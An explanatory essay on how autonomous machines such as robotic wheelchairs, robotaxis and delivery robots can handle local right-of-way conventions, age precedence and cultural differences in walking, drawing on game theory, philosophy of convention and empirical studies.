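# Local Social Norms and Autonomous Machines: Right of Way, Age and Culture

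## Conventions, social norms and traffic law

Local social norms are the unwritten rules by which people in a particular place settle which side to pass on, how close to come and who goes first. Autonomous systems, meaning machines that choose their own movements without moment-to-moment human control, have to move among people who follow those rules. Suppose a teenager, an old man and an occupied robotic wheelchair reach a doorway at almost the same moment, and only one can fit through at a time. The old man may expect to go first because of his age, and the teenager because he got there half a second sooner. Both may hold back because someone is in a wheelchair. The chair's software has a second or two to act, and if it waits while they hold back, nobody gets through.

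Robotaxis face the same difficulty at junctions, as do delivery robots on narrow pavements and guide robots, which lead blind people, at the same doorways as the wheelchair. Each of these machines also affects bystanders who never agreed to deal with it.

### How a planner weighs its options

A robot's planner is the software that chooses its path and speed. It assigns a number, called a cost, to each undesirable position or movement and searches for a path with a low total. Johnson and Kuipers (2018), in *Socially-Aware Navigation Using Topological Maps and Social Norm Learning*, describe such a planner for Vulcan, a robotic wheelchair at the University of Michigan. It plans about five seconds ahead, compares possible paths by their progress and collision risk, chooses the best, and repeats this several times a second.

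Vulcan's map is a grid, and the cost of each free cell is the sum of an obstacle cost and a social cost. The obstacle cost is zero beyond a distance D from the nearest obstacle. At a shorter distance d, it equals α((D − d)/D)^β, where the engineers set the constants α and β. For example, if D is 1 metre, α is 10 and β is 2, a cell half a metre from a wall has an obstacle cost of 2.5, and a cell 20 centimetres from it has an obstacle cost of 6.4. The social cost is higher where people seldom walk. If 80% of people in a corridor keep right and the social cost has a weight of 5, a position on the left has a social cost of 4 and one on the right has a social cost of 1. The chair then keeps right until something on that side, such as a parked trolley, adds more than 3 to the cost.

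This kind of planner represents a norm as a number that other numbers can outweigh, and applies it only to the choice the engineers attached it to. Vulcan learned where to travel across the width of a corridor and where to cross the boundary between two areas, such as a doorway. Neither determines whether the chair should let the old man through first. That would require another penalty, for moving ahead of someone with precedence, and somebody would have to decide who has precedence.

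### Regularities, conventions, norms and laws

*A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (Malle, Rosen and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes norms from widespread preferences. Queuing at a coffee counter is a norm because people both do it and demand it of each other. Taking milk in coffee is only a behavioural regularity, something people mostly do whether or not anyone thinks they should. A camera that counts what people do will record both behaviours in the same way, without showing which one people demand.

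A convention is a regularity that each person wants to follow as long as others do, and that another regularity could have replaced equally well. The standard account comes from the philosopher David Lewis, whose 1969 definition the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives in full. A regularity R is a convention in some recurring situation if:

- everyone conforms to R;
- everyone expects everyone else to conform;
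- everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
- everyone prefers that all conform, provided that at least all but one do;
- some rival regularity, incompatible with R, would have served on the same terms.

All of this must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Driving on the right meets these conditions. Each driver keeps right because the others do, and would be just as willing to keep left if the others did.

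Philosophers have attacked almost every clause of Lewis's definition of convention. Tyler Burge objected that people can follow a convention without knowing that any alternative exists, and imagined an isolated society whose members believe theirs is the only possible language. Walkers may likewise not realize that they could keep to the other side of a corridor, so an engineer who asks them what their conventions are may learn little. Margaret Gilbert objected that the definition doesn't say people should follow a convention. Lewis had anticipated this objection. He argued that someone who breaks a convention acts against other people's preferences as well as his own, so others will tend to reproach him, and conventions will tend to become norms. Gilbert replied that a tendency to become a norm is not part of what a convention is.

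A social norm is a rule that people follow because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of breaches. This definition is close to that of the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri. According to *Norms in the Wild*, a review of one of her books in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she treats norms as rules that people prefer to follow if they hold certain expectations. These can be empirical expectations about what others do or normative expectations about what others think one ought to do.

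Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, distinguishes norms from conventions by the interests at stake. Under a convention, everyone's interests align. A man who bows where everybody else shakes hands embarrasses himself, and the others have little reason to punish him. Social norms arise where a person could gain by breaking them. Her model is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does best by defecting while the other cooperates, so both defect and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Once a norm of cooperation exists, disapproval makes defecting less rewarding, so that each player does best to cooperate if the other does. The situation is then stable if everyone follows the norm or if nobody does. Pushing in at a queue or a merging lane has this structure.

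In Bicchieri's account, people's allegiance to a moral rule does not depend on what others do, so a count of local behaviour cannot weaken it. Someone who hasn't paid club dues can reasonably plead that nobody else pays, but a soldier who has killed a prisoner is not excused because other soldiers did the same. Traffic law differs from all these kinds of rule in its origin. The state explicitly sets out the law, whom it binds and what happens to those who break it, whereas most social norms have no author or date of origin.

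Right of way is the entitlement to go first where two paths meet, and it can rest on law or custom. Yielding means slowing, stopping or stepping aside so that another can go first. A person may yield because of law or custom, or for neither reason.

### The passing-side game

Two people walk towards each other along a corridor, and each can keep to their own right or left. If they make the same choice, they pass smoothly and each scores 1. Otherwise, they end up face to face and each scores 0.

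| | Other keeps right | Other keeps left |
|---|---|---|
| **Newcomer keeps right** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Newcomer keeps left** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let p be the share of local people who keep right, and suppose a meeting scores 1 if both people keep to the same side and 0 otherwise. A newcomer can expect an average score of p by keeping right and 1 − p by keeping left. Keeping right is therefore better exactly when p is greater than 1 − p, that is, when more than half of local people keep right. If 70 in 100 do so, the newcomer averages 0.7 by keeping right and 0.3 by keeping left. At exactly one half the choice makes no difference, but one more person keeping right is enough to make it the better choice for the next newcomer.

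*Collective Information Processing and Pattern Formation in swarms, flocks and crowds* (2010) describes how a slight, random majority in a crowd reinforces itself until most people use one side. Simulations predict that different regions will settle on different sides. *Experimental study of the behavioural mechanisms underlying self-organization in human crowds* (2009) attributes the preferred side to convention rather than to the asymmetry of the body or the direction of car traffic, since walkers in some areas of Great Britain keep right although cars there keep left. The explanation by convention is an interpretation, and the paper proposes testing it by looking for a side preference in crowded places that have no cars.

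The table stays the same if "right" and "left" are swapped throughout. A machine given the payoffs, the width of the corridor and a complete description of human anatomy would therefore still have no grounds for choosing a side. It also needs p, a fact about local history that it must either be told or learn by observation.

A machine can learn a strong custom by watching only a few people. If 80% of people keep right, a machine that observes five walkers unconnected to each other and copies the majority will choose the right-hand side about 94 times in 100. If only 55% keep right, it will do so about 59 times in 100. But a mistake matters less in the second case. If p is the share of people who keep right, the loss from choosing the wrong side is 2p − 1 per meeting, which is 0.6 in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

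The doorway is a harder game, because going first is usually better than going second. Lewis's framework covers this too, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a dropped telephone call. Each caller would rather the other rang back, but if both ring they get a busy signal, and if both wait they never talk. Suppose the person who goes first through the doorway gets 2 points, the person who goes second gets 1, and both get 0 if they collide or both wait. If nothing distinguishes the two people, the only stable strategy they can share is for each to step forward with probability 2/3. They then collide or both wait five times in nine, and each averages 2/3 of a point.

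A signal that both can see and that gives each of them priority half of the time raises the average to 1.5. A traffic light is such a signal at a junction. A difference in age can serve the same purpose at a doorway if both people read it the same way, but unlike a light, it favours the same person every time the two meet.

### Escalators, left turns and headlights

Escalator use in Japan involves a convention, a social norm and an ordinance. People stand on the left in Tokyo and on the right in Osaka. Ryall, in *Japan’s Nagoya city deploys ‘Stop and Stand Squad’*, gives the usual account, which extends this contrast to the east and west of the country, but "the west" is too broad. The anthropologist Masakazu Toki (斗鬼), in *あける*, an essay on leaving one side open, finds right-hand standing only in the Osaka–Kobe area and its commuter belt, as far west as Himeji. Beyond it, at the main stations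 of Okayama, Hiroshima, Fukuoka and Kagoshima, people stand on the left.

Toki's history shows that there was little logic in which side escalator users came to stand on. Around 1967, Umeda station in Osaka began asking passengers to leave the left side free for people in a hurry. Tokyo's habit of standing on the left arose around 1989 without any announcement. A newspaper called it the "London method", although Londoners stand on the right. Toki's general rule is that people follow a station's instruction if there is one, and otherwise stand on the side that slower traffic uses on the road. A machine that inferred the standing side from the driving side would be right in Tokyo but wrong in London and Osaka.

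Which side of an escalator to stand on is a convention, while the expectation that riders keep the other side open is a social norm. This norm disadvantages some people, including those who can hold a handrail with only one hand. The Government of Japan's *Using Elevators and Escalators Safely in Japan* (2026) urges riders to stand on both sides but acknowledges that many still leave one free. It cites a survey by the Japan Elevator Association in which 90.2% of respondents agreed that people should stop walking on escalators. The survey may overstate opposition to walking, because the association campaigns against it and a safety message is easy to agree with. Even so, Bicchieri's account would predict a gap between opinion and behaviour, because people act more reliably on what they believe others expect of them than on what they privately favour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's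 *Social Norms* also notes that many norms persist although they are inefficient and widely unpopular.

Nagoya has tried to replace the norm with a law. Its *Ordinance for Promotion of Safer Usage of Escalators*, in force since 2023, requires riders to stand still on either side but carries no penalty. Tokyo Weekender cites a survey in which 93.3% of riders complied, while Ryall reports that plenty of people still walk and that the city pays a squad to stop them. Both reports can be true, because 93.3% compliance leaves about one rider in fifteen walking, which could mean several a minute on a busy escalator. A guide robot in Nagoya could comply by having its user stand on either side, but someone could still push past.

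The "Pittsburgh left" is a local custom that conflicts with the law. When a light turns green in Pittsburgh, the first driver waiting to turn left often goes ahead of the oncoming traffic. *'Pittsburgh Left' seen by many as a local right*, from the news outlet TribLIVE, contrasts the habit with Pennsylvania's driver's manual, which requires drivers turning left to yield to vehicles coming straight on. *When Can You Make a Pittsburgh Left?*, in Pittsburgh Magazine, reports that the city's former mayor Bill Peduto praised the turn as a kindness, and that the American football player Le'Veon Bell complained after a driver cut in front of him and waved his thanks. Bell objected that he had never given the go-ahead. In his view, the turn is a courtesy for the oncoming driver to offer, so a driver who takes it uninvited breaks the custom as well as the law.

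Spotlight PA confirms that oncoming drivers often consent to the turn, but also reports critics' objection that nobody has asked the people crossing the street. A robotaxi that accepted the offer would rely on an agreement between two vehicles while a pedestrian bore part of the risk. A redesign can also end the custom at a single intersection. *Pittsburgh's newly redesigned intersection is decidedly anti-Pittsburgh Left*, in Pittsburgh City Paper, reports that new signals at 40th Street and Penn Avenue let traffic going straight clear first, and that Peduto's own chief of staff helped lead the change. None of these reports counts how often drivers make the turn or how often the other driver agrees.

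An oncoming driver in Pittsburgh may flash the headlights to offer the turn. In other places, drivers flash to warn others to keep clear because they are coming through. The code is arbitrary in Lewis's sense, but mistaking a warning for an offer is far worse than the reverse, which only wastes a few seconds. The machine would pull out in front of a driver who does not intend to slow down. Until the local meaning is established, a cautious planner would do better not to treat a flash as permission.

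### Written rules and context

Machines have many more written rules to follow on roads than on pavements. *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for region-specific reasoning about driving, includes a traffic-rule handbook for Japan. Under its rules, cars keep left and generally may not turn on red. Drivers must stop before a railway crossing and look both ways, and pedestrians have right of way on pedestrian crossings. Cyclists turning right must ride straight to the far side, stop, turn to face the new direction and wait for the next signal. Engineers can write most of these rules into a planner as fixed limits, but some require judgement, such as the rule that a driver turning right must wait for a "safe gap".

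People need no licence or test to walk, and few painted lines tell them where to go. Collisions between pedestrians seldom do as much damage as car crashes, so legislators have had less reason to specify who goes first through a door. A machine on a pavement or in a corridor therefore has to rely more on convention and social norms than it would on a road, and those depend on context.

Malle and colleagues define a norm as something that prescribes or prohibits an action, with some degree of force, in a particular community and context, and that some share of the community actually obeys. They showed 80 online participants pictures of scenes such as a library, a beach, a cave and a restaurant, and asked what people are supposed to do there or are not allowed to do. Among the ten most common answers of each kind for each of eight scenes, 70 of the 80 prescriptions belonged to one scene only,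 compared with 37 of the 80 prohibitions. Scenes as different as a beach and a library were bound to produce different lists, and a corridor and a doorway in the same building would surely share more norms. The difference between the two figures is more useful to a designer, because it suggests that a robot can transfer prohibitions between places more safely than prescriptions.

Escalator conventions can vary within a city. Toki finds that some Kyoto stations follow Osaka's convention because of Osaka commuters, while the bullet-train station, which is full of tourists, tends to follow Tokyo's. Crowding also changes behaviour. Ohtake and Kishimoto (2017), in *A Study on the Pedestrians' Walking Behavior on Escalators at Railway Stations*, observed eight busy stations and found that more passengers walked on an escalator when more people were using it. Vulcan's software allows for crowding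 at doorways by keeping separate counts for different numbers of oncoming people.

Role matters because norms mark out what is appropriate "for various members in different situations" (*The Psychology of Normative Cognition*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A nurse and a visitor do not have the same claim to go first through a ward door. The task can also change who goes first. A nurse hurrying to an emergency has a claim that the same nurse lacks on the way to lunch. The emergency is a defeater, a stated circumstance in which one rule gives way to another. Some defeaters are harder to notice. If the old man at the doorway is holding the door open for the others, he has given up his turn, and a wheelchair that waits for him because he is the eldest will keep all three of them standing there.

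## Precedence between age groups

People might let an old man through a doorway first for different reasons. They may believe that age gives him a higher rank, or they may think he is frail and could fall if somebody brushed past him. They may also just need a way to decide who goes first, and a difference in age is easy to see. Children often get special treatment too, because they are small, misjudge traffic and move suddenly.

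Any of these reasons can support age precedence, a norm under which people's relative ages determine who goes first. They support different orders when, for example, a fit man of 70 meets a woman of 40 on crutches.

| Reason | Who goes first | What a machine must perceive |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for rank | The man | Which of them is older |
| Protection of the frail | The woman | Gait, balance and walking aids |
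| Protection of children | Neither has a claim | Whether either is a child |
| Tie-break | Whoever the local rule favours | The feature that the rule uses |

A machine that had only seen frail old men go ahead of healthy young ones could not tell whether they went first because of their age or their frailty. It would have to guess whether a young woman on crutches should also go first.

### Rank and protection

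The Confucian principle of order between elder and younger, *zhang you you xu* in Chinese and *jangyuyuseo* in Korean, is a well-known expression of respect for rank. The *Mencius*, which collects the teachings of a philosopher of the fourth century BC, lists it among five basic human relations. Another passage describes walking slowly behind an elder as respectful and hurrying ahead as disrespectful. The book also restricts the principle, since age counts most in the village but rank counts most at court. An engineer would have to observe people in Seoul or Taipei to learn what they do at a doorway today, because these passages can't show that.

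There are physical reasons to protect the frail. According to *Why Are Older Adults More at Risk as Pedestrians?*, a systematic review, people over 65 made up 18.5% of the population of Great Britain in 2018 but 23% of the pedestrians injured or killed. These figures don't account for how far each age group walks. Older people also walk 0.5 to 0.8 feet per second more slowly, according to the AAA Foundation, an American road-safety research charity. The foundation found that crossing signals timed for 4 feet per second, the speed American guidance then recommended, were too fast for an older person at the 15th percentile, who walks more slowly than 85% of that age group. Signals timed for 3.5 feet per second would generally be slow enough.

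A pedestrian takes 10 seconds to cross a 40-foot road at 4 feet per second, and about 11.4 seconds at 3.5 feet per second. Letting a slow walker go first does not give them the extra time they need. If a delivery robot lets an old woman onto a narrow pavement ahead of it and then follows close behind her, it gives her precedence without protecting her. Children also need more than precedence. A child at the kerb may run out regardless of whose turn it is, so a robotaxi should slow down even where it has right of way.

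Traffic law in several countries protects both children and older people. Germany's road traffic regulations require drivers to rule out any danger to children, older people and people who need help, in particular by slowing down and being ready to brake. Japan's Road Traffic Act requires drivers to stop or slow down for children walking without a guardian and for older pedestrians who have difficulty walking. The Japanese duty towards older people therefore depends on frailty, while the German one also covers a fit 70-year-old. Under France's 1985 law on road accidents, pedestrians under 16 or over 70 receive compensation for their injuries whatever their own fault, unless they deliberately sought the harm. All three laws apply between vehicles and pedestrians, and none settles which of two pedestrians goes first.

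### The doorway as a game

A tie-break can be useful even if nobody is frail and nobody cares about rank. In the earlier version of the doorway game, a collision scored 0, the same as both people waiting. But a powered wheelchair can break somebody's ankle, so suppose that each person loses 10 points in a collision and the other scores stay the same.

| | Other goes | Other waits |
|---|---|---|
| **First person goes** | −10, −10 | 2, 1 |
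| **First person waits** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

Suppose nothing distinguishes the two people and each goes with probability p. Going then scores −10p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 12p on average, and waiting scores p. In a symmetric equilibrium, where both people use the same strategy and neither can do better by changing it, these averages must be equal, so p = 2/13. Each person goes about 15% of the time and averages about 0.15 points. Both wait in 72% of meetings, exactly one goes in 26%, and they collide in the remaining 2%.

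More generally, if a collision costs c, each person goes with probability 2/(3 + c). Raising the cost from 10 to 100 lowers that probability to about 0.02. Collisions almost disappear, but both people wait in 96% of meetings. Without a tie-break, a sensible planner will therefore make a machine wait at the door more often if it could do more damage.

When both people interpret a difference in age the same way, their average score still rises to 1.5, which is now nearly ten times the score without a rule. If the older person always goes first, neither gains by breaking the rule. The older person would drop from 2 to 0 by waiting, and the younger from 1 to −10 by going.

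All of this remains true if "older" and "younger" change places. "Old first" and "young first" are equally stable and produce the same average, and "taller first" would too. Age has one advantage over height, because most people who give way when young will have priority when they are old. But two students who are both 20 need some other tie-break.

### A machine with the wrong rule

Suppose a 50-year-old wheelchair user lives in a town where older people go first, but the manufacturer has set the chair to let younger people go first.

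| Person at the door | What the person does | What the chair does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 75 | Goes | Goes | Collision, −10 each |
| Aged 20 | Waits | Waits | Deadlock, 0 each |

If the chair meets both kinds of person equally often, everyone averages −5, which is far worse than having no rule. The opposite mistake swaps the two outcomes. A chair set to "old first" in a town that follows "young first" would risk a collision with the 20-year-old and reach a standstill with the 75-year-old.

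A chair that always waited would do better, because its user would score 1 with the 75-year-old and 0 with the 20-year-old, an average of 0.5. The game also exaggerates the harm of deadlock, because it allows each person only one move. A real 20-year-old would probably step forward after a second or two, or wave the chair through, but a collision can't be undone.

The chair should go first only if the other person is very likely to wait. Let q be the probability that they will. Going scores 2q − 10(1 − q) on average and waiting scores 1 − q, so going is better only when q is above 11/13, or about 85%. If a collision scored 0 instead of −10, the threshold would be one third. A planner with little information about local custom should therefore wait unless it has good evidence that the other person will.

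People can treat the wheelchair as being the same age as its user. A delivery robot has no age that anybody at the door would recognize, so a rule about old and young doesn't determine its place in the order. Its makers have to decide separately how it should behave towards people.

### Who steps aside on foot

Stulp, Buunk and colleagues (2015), in *Human Height Is Positively Related to Interpersonal Dominance in Dyadic Interactions*, observed a situation very close to the doorway game on a pavement outside a Dutch supermarket, at a point too narrow for two people to pass. Scaffolding narrowed the pavement at first, and the researchers used bicycles once it was gone. Over six days, observers across the street recorded 92 pairs of people who reached the narrow point from opposite directions at exactly the same time. They estimated heights from chalk lines on the wall, judged ages by eye and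 noted who went first.

The researchers were studying height. They analysed 46 pairs of people of the same sex but different heights, with perceived ages from 16 to 75. Because age might also affect who yields, they adjusted for the difference in perceived age and repeated the analysis using only pairs no more than 15 years apart. They concluded that taller people are more likely to take precedence. However, the sample is small, and the observers knew what the study was testing.

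In a second study, assistants between 1.60 and 2.00 metres tall walked against the flow of a busy shopping street while observers recorded how 1,108 pedestrians reacted. Physical contact followed in 70% of cases when the pedestrian didn't step aside and in 25% when they did. People evidently tolerate a lot of this contact, so a collision between two walkers warrants a much smaller penalty than the 10 points in the wheelchair game. A much heavier machine that took gaps as readily as pedestrians do would risk more harmful collisions.

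Height also complicates learning age precedence from counts of who yields to whom. Children are shorter than adults, and old people are on average shorter than young adults. If people tend to let taller people go first, children and old people will yield more often than they would because of age alone. A machine trained on raw counts might then learn a local "young adults first" rule that doesn't exist.

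No published study appears to compare how age affects precedence between pedestrians in different cultures, so the claim that old people go first through doors in one country and not in another rests on etiquette and anecdote. A fair comparison would need pairs of the same sex and similar height but different ages, observed at similar bottlenecks in, say, Seoul and a Dutch city. Researchers would need about 200 pairs in each place to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 60:40 split in favour of the old from an even one. The supermarket study produced 46 usable pairs in six days, and at that rate each city would take nearly a month to observe.

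Drivers' behaviour is also hard to interpret. A driver who stops for an old woman may be respecting her age, allowing for her slower walk, or reacting to her after having had longer to notice her. Researchers who count how many drivers yield to pedestrians of each age cannot isolate the effect of age unless they control for the car's speed and distance, the number of people waiting and their walking pace.

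### Whom a car should spare

Far more data exist on how age affects whom people would spare in an unavoidable accident than on how it affects who should go first. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) used a website to ask visitors what a self-driving car should do in such an accident. In one example the brakes fail, and the car can either kill three old people who are crossing against the signal or swerve and kill its passengers, two adults and a boy. The researchers collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Each session contained 13 dilemmas, which varied nine factors at once and at random, including age, the number of people and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. This let the researchers estimate how much each factor contributed to the choices.

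The probability of sparing young characters was 0.49 higher than that of sparing old ones. In a choice between a young group and an old one, that corresponds to saving the young about three times in four. The researchers grouped 130 countries by how similar their answers were and found three clusters. The preference for the young was much weaker in an Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, than in a Western one. It was stronger in a Southern cluster of Latin American countries and some with French influence. Participants from collectivist cultures, which Awad and colleagues describe as emphasizing respect for older members, also showed a weaker preference for the young.

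Quartz's *The East and West have very different ideas on who to save* reported that the Eastern cluster was more likely to prefer saving older people over the young. This overstates the finding, which was that the cluster had a weaker preference for saving the young, not that it preferred saving the old.

Visitors to the website selected themselves, and PBS's *In a crash, should self-driving cars save passengers or pedestrians?* pointed out that huge areas of Africa, Asia, South America and the Middle East had no participants. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may be unrepresentative. They are somewhat reassured that their clusters resemble established cultural groupings, which would be unlikely if the differences between countries were noise. This is a fair defence of the differences but a weaker one of the size of the preference in any single country, because people who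 play an online game about driverless cars could differ from their neighbours in the same way everywhere.

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, made a more basic criticism. They argued that the Moral Machine gave people no way to ask for equal treatment, because it made them choose one group or the other. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain simpler questions, one feature at a time. Participants who had to choose gave much the same answers as the Moral Machine's visitors. When others could also choose to treat both groups' lives equally, most of them did. In a further study, 89.9% of 993 Americans preferred a car that ignored personal features such as age to one that took them into account.

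Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, accept that about 80% of participants chose equal treatment for children and old people, but they object to the wording of the options. The first two mentioned killing. The third, equal treatment, did not, although it could have been worded as killing children and old people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had tried to meet this objection with another study, in which the third option did mention killing. Most people still wanted the car to ignore features such as gender and fitness, but Awad and colleagues note that support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions.

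Their reply also draws on unpublished answers from 585,531 Moral Machine users, who had set a slider for each factor. The age slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and users could choose the middle to express equality. Their answers still leaned towards the young. However, the sliders started from positions estimated from each user's earlier choices, which may have influenced their final answers. Users had tended to save high-status characters in the dilemmas but chose equality on the social status slider, so people's choices under pressure may contain biases that they reject when asked directly.

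Bigman and Gray sampled only two Western countries, so the exchange leaves open whether people in Japan or Indonesia would choose equal treatment as often.

A robot could not work out who should go first through a door from data on whom people would save in a crash, even if the data were perfect. In the crash, one group lives and the other dies, whereas everyone gets through the door within a few seconds. Someone may, without inconsistency, want to save a child because the child has more life ahead and hold the door for a grandmother out of respect. An engineer who applied the crash result to doorways would make robots let the young go first, even in places where people defer to their elders.

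The visitors to the Moral Machine were also onlookers, so they did not have to predict what anyone else would do, as two people meeting at a doorway must. The dilemmas did not measure the expectations on which a social norm depends, either. Respect for elders may well contribute to both the weaker Eastern preference for saving the young and deference at doors, but a correlation between countries on that preference does not measure deference at doors.

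### Judging age by sight

The Moral Machine's car identified every character as a child or an adult with complete certainty, which Awad and colleagues admit is technologically unrealistic. A real machine has to judge age from a camera image as it approaches. People can find this difficult too. In the Dutch shopping street, Stulp and colleagues did not record pedestrians' ages because an experimenter could not assess them accurately while also dodging the crowd.

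Software can estimate age fairly accurately from a good photograph of a face. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) tested age-estimation algorithms for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on about eleven million official photographs. On one set of visa photographs, the best average error fell from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 years in 2024. In the August 2025 edition, an algorithm from the company Cognitec had an average error of 2.4 years on arrest photographs of people aged 18 to 24, and 3.1 years on border photographs of the same age group. Accuracy varied with image quality, sex, region of birth and age.

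Errors in age estimation have continued to fall. *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*, from the trade publication Biometric Update, gives a best average error of 2.5 years for South Asian women in February 2026. By May, according to the same publication's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*, the newest algorithms were also reducing the differences between demographic groups.

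A robot rarely gets as good a view of a face as the border photographs provide. Those photographs come from an officer's webcam, and NIST describes frequent problems with lighting and turned heads, but the eyes in them are still 38 pixels apart on average. A robot's camera that is 1,920 pixels wide and has a 90-degree field of view would capture eyes that far apart only when the person was about 1.6 metres away. At 5 metres, they would be about 12 pixels apart. If the robot and the person approach each other at a combined 2 metres per second, a face that is large enough at 1.6 metres leaves the planner 0.8 of a second to act. NIST has begun to address the effect of image size. Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance* reports that NIST's results now show error by the distance between the pupils.

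To apply age precedence, the wheelchair only needs to determine whether the other person is older than its user. Suppose its age estimates are off by 3 years on average, with errors that are normally distributed and unbiased. Given its user's age, it could identify the older person with 85% confidence once the other person appeared about four years older or younger. If poor images raised the average error to 8 years, the gap would have to be about ten years. The chair could therefore tell a teenager from an old man easily enough, but would mostly fail with people close in age, for whom the rule gives little guidance anyway.

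Doubts about age and custom combine, however. Suppose the chair is 95% sure that the old go first locally and 88% sure that its user is the older of the two. If the only alternative is "young first", it can be only about 84% sure that the other person will wait, which is just below the threshold for going. The other person also has to judge age by sight. A user of 60 who looks 45 may be treated as a 45-year-old, so the chair would do better to estimate how old its user looks than to rely on a date of birth.

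A machine has to detect a person before it can estimate their age, and detectors miss children more often than adults. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) found higher miss rates for children in 82% of the methods it tested and in all 24 of the best performers. It suggested that detectors are trained on fewer examples of children, who are a minority of the population and are often at school when researchers collect street images. It also suggested that children are harder to detect because they are smaller and they run, play and bend down.

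Later detectors also missed children more often than adults. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight detectors on four datasets and found an average difference of 20.14% between the miss rates for children and adults. Children had a significantly higher miss rate in 30 of the 32 pairings of detector and dataset. These tests used only camera images, and a robotaxi that also measures distance with lasers (lidar) may miss fewer children. But a robotaxi cannot yield to a child it has not detected, whatever rule of precedence it follows, so it should slow down near schools and playgrounds before any child comes into view.

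## Cultural difference and how people walk

Culture here means the habits and expectations that people learn from and share with those around them. Some of these concern walking, such as which side to keep to and how much jostling to put up with. Most of the research compares countries, and the results are hard to interpret because countries also differ in weather, buildings and the number of people on the street.

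### What counts as cultural

Suppose researchers time walkers in two cities and find an average speed of 1.4 metres per second in one and 1.2 in the other. People in the slower city may have learned to walk more slowly, but at least five other factors could explain the difference.

| Factor | How it could slow people down | How to rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Crowding | The slower city has fuller pavements | Compare places with the same number of people per square metre |
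| Layout | Its pavements are narrower or run past more shop windows | Build the same corridor in both cities |
| Law | It bans walking on escalators | Compare places where neither city has such a rule |
| Climate | It was 35 °C that day | Measure at similar temperatures |
| Sampling | Researchers timed museum visitors there and students in the other city | Match people by age, sex and purpose |

A difference that remains after all five checks is good evidence of culture, but the checks can also exclude differences that are cultural. For example, a city may ban walking on escalators because its residents already disapprove of it. A researcher who excludes all behavior covered by law would then miss part of the culture.

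A delivery robot that stays on one street can copy the local walking pace whatever the reason for it, but the reason matters once conditions change. If people walk slowly because the street is crowded, the robot should speed up at night when the street empties. Engineers who attributed the slow pace to national character would keep the robot slow all night, and would probably set every other robot in the country to the same speed.

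Ornelas, Smith and Mansouri, in *Redefining culture in cultural robotics*, object that robotics mostly treats culture as nationality, which ignores subcultures, hides finer differences, and leaves out refugees and stateless people. In Kyoto, for example, escalator habits differ between stations. They prefer to define culture as something that emerges, and they conclude that engineers cannot explicitly program cultural behaviour into a robot. That conclusion seems too strong for a simple convention. An engineer can program a wheelchair to keep left where most people keep left, and it will get past most of them smoothly.

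### How much two groups overlap

Even a real cultural difference may be little help in predicting what an individual prefers. In an invented example, people in one country want a stranger to stay 100 cm away on average, and people in another want 110 cm. In both countries, preferences follow a normal distribution, and the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary, is 25 cm.

Between two people chosen at random, one from each country, the gap in preferences averages 10 cm, with a standard deviation of √(25² + 25²), or about 35 cm. The person from the "distant" country therefore prefers more space in only about 61% of pairs, and a guess based on the national averages would be wrong for the other 39%. A survey of 100 people in each country would still usually find a statistically significant difference, because averages over many people vary much less than individuals do.

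For a robot, the variation within each country matters more than the difference between the two countries. A robot that kept to the first country's average of 100 cm would come too close for half the people there. To satisfy 90% of people, it would have to stay about 32 cm beyond the local average, or a total of 132 cm in the first country and 142 cm in the second. A robot set to 132 cm would still satisfy about 81% of people in the second country.

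Some of the differences in how much distance people want have causes that a camera can't detect. PsyPost's *People with a history of child maltreatment prefer larger social distances* describes a study in several countries. In every one, people who reported more maltreatment in childhood wanted more distance from both strangers and friends.

### Preferred distances in 42 countries

*Preferred Interpersonal Distances* (Sorokowska, Sorokowski and colleagues, 2017) is the largest international comparison of personal space, the distance within which a person is uncomfortable with another's approach. In 2013, 8,943 people at 53 sites in 42 countries filled in the same paper form, which showed a human figure at each end of a scale from 0 to 220 cm. Participants imagined themselves as one figure and marked how close the other could come for a comfortable conversation. They did this for a stranger,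 an acquaintance and someone close to them.

Preferred distances varied significantly between countries. Sorokowska and colleagues chart the national averages, and MinnPost's *How we define 'personal space' varies from person to person* (2017) gives figures for some of them. People in Argentina preferred the shortest distance from strangers, about 31 inches (79 cm), and people in Romania the longest, about 55 inches (140 cm). The United States ranked next to Germany, with the thirteenth-shortest distance at about 35 inches (89 cm).

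These figures do not fit the overall averages that Sorokowska and colleagues report, which are 135.1 cm for strangers, 91.7 cm for acquaintances and 31.9 cm for close persons. The average for strangers can hardly be 135 cm if the highest national average was about 140 cm and the United States was near 89 cm. All three reported averages also match the intercepts of the paper's statistical models to the first decimal place. An intercept is the distance a model predicts when every other variable is zero, which need not be the average answer. 135 cm is therefore probably the wrong worldwide default for an engineer to use.

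The survey undermines the anthropologist Edward Hall's 1960s division of the world into "contact" cultures, which included southern Europe, Latin America and the Arab countries, and "non-contact" cultures in North America, northern Europe and Asia. Argentina and Peru had the two shortest distances to strangers, as Hall would have expected. But Austria was among the five countries with the shortest distances, and Saudi Arabia was among the five with the longest, so a robot that relied on Hall's division would come too close to strangers in Saudi Arabia.

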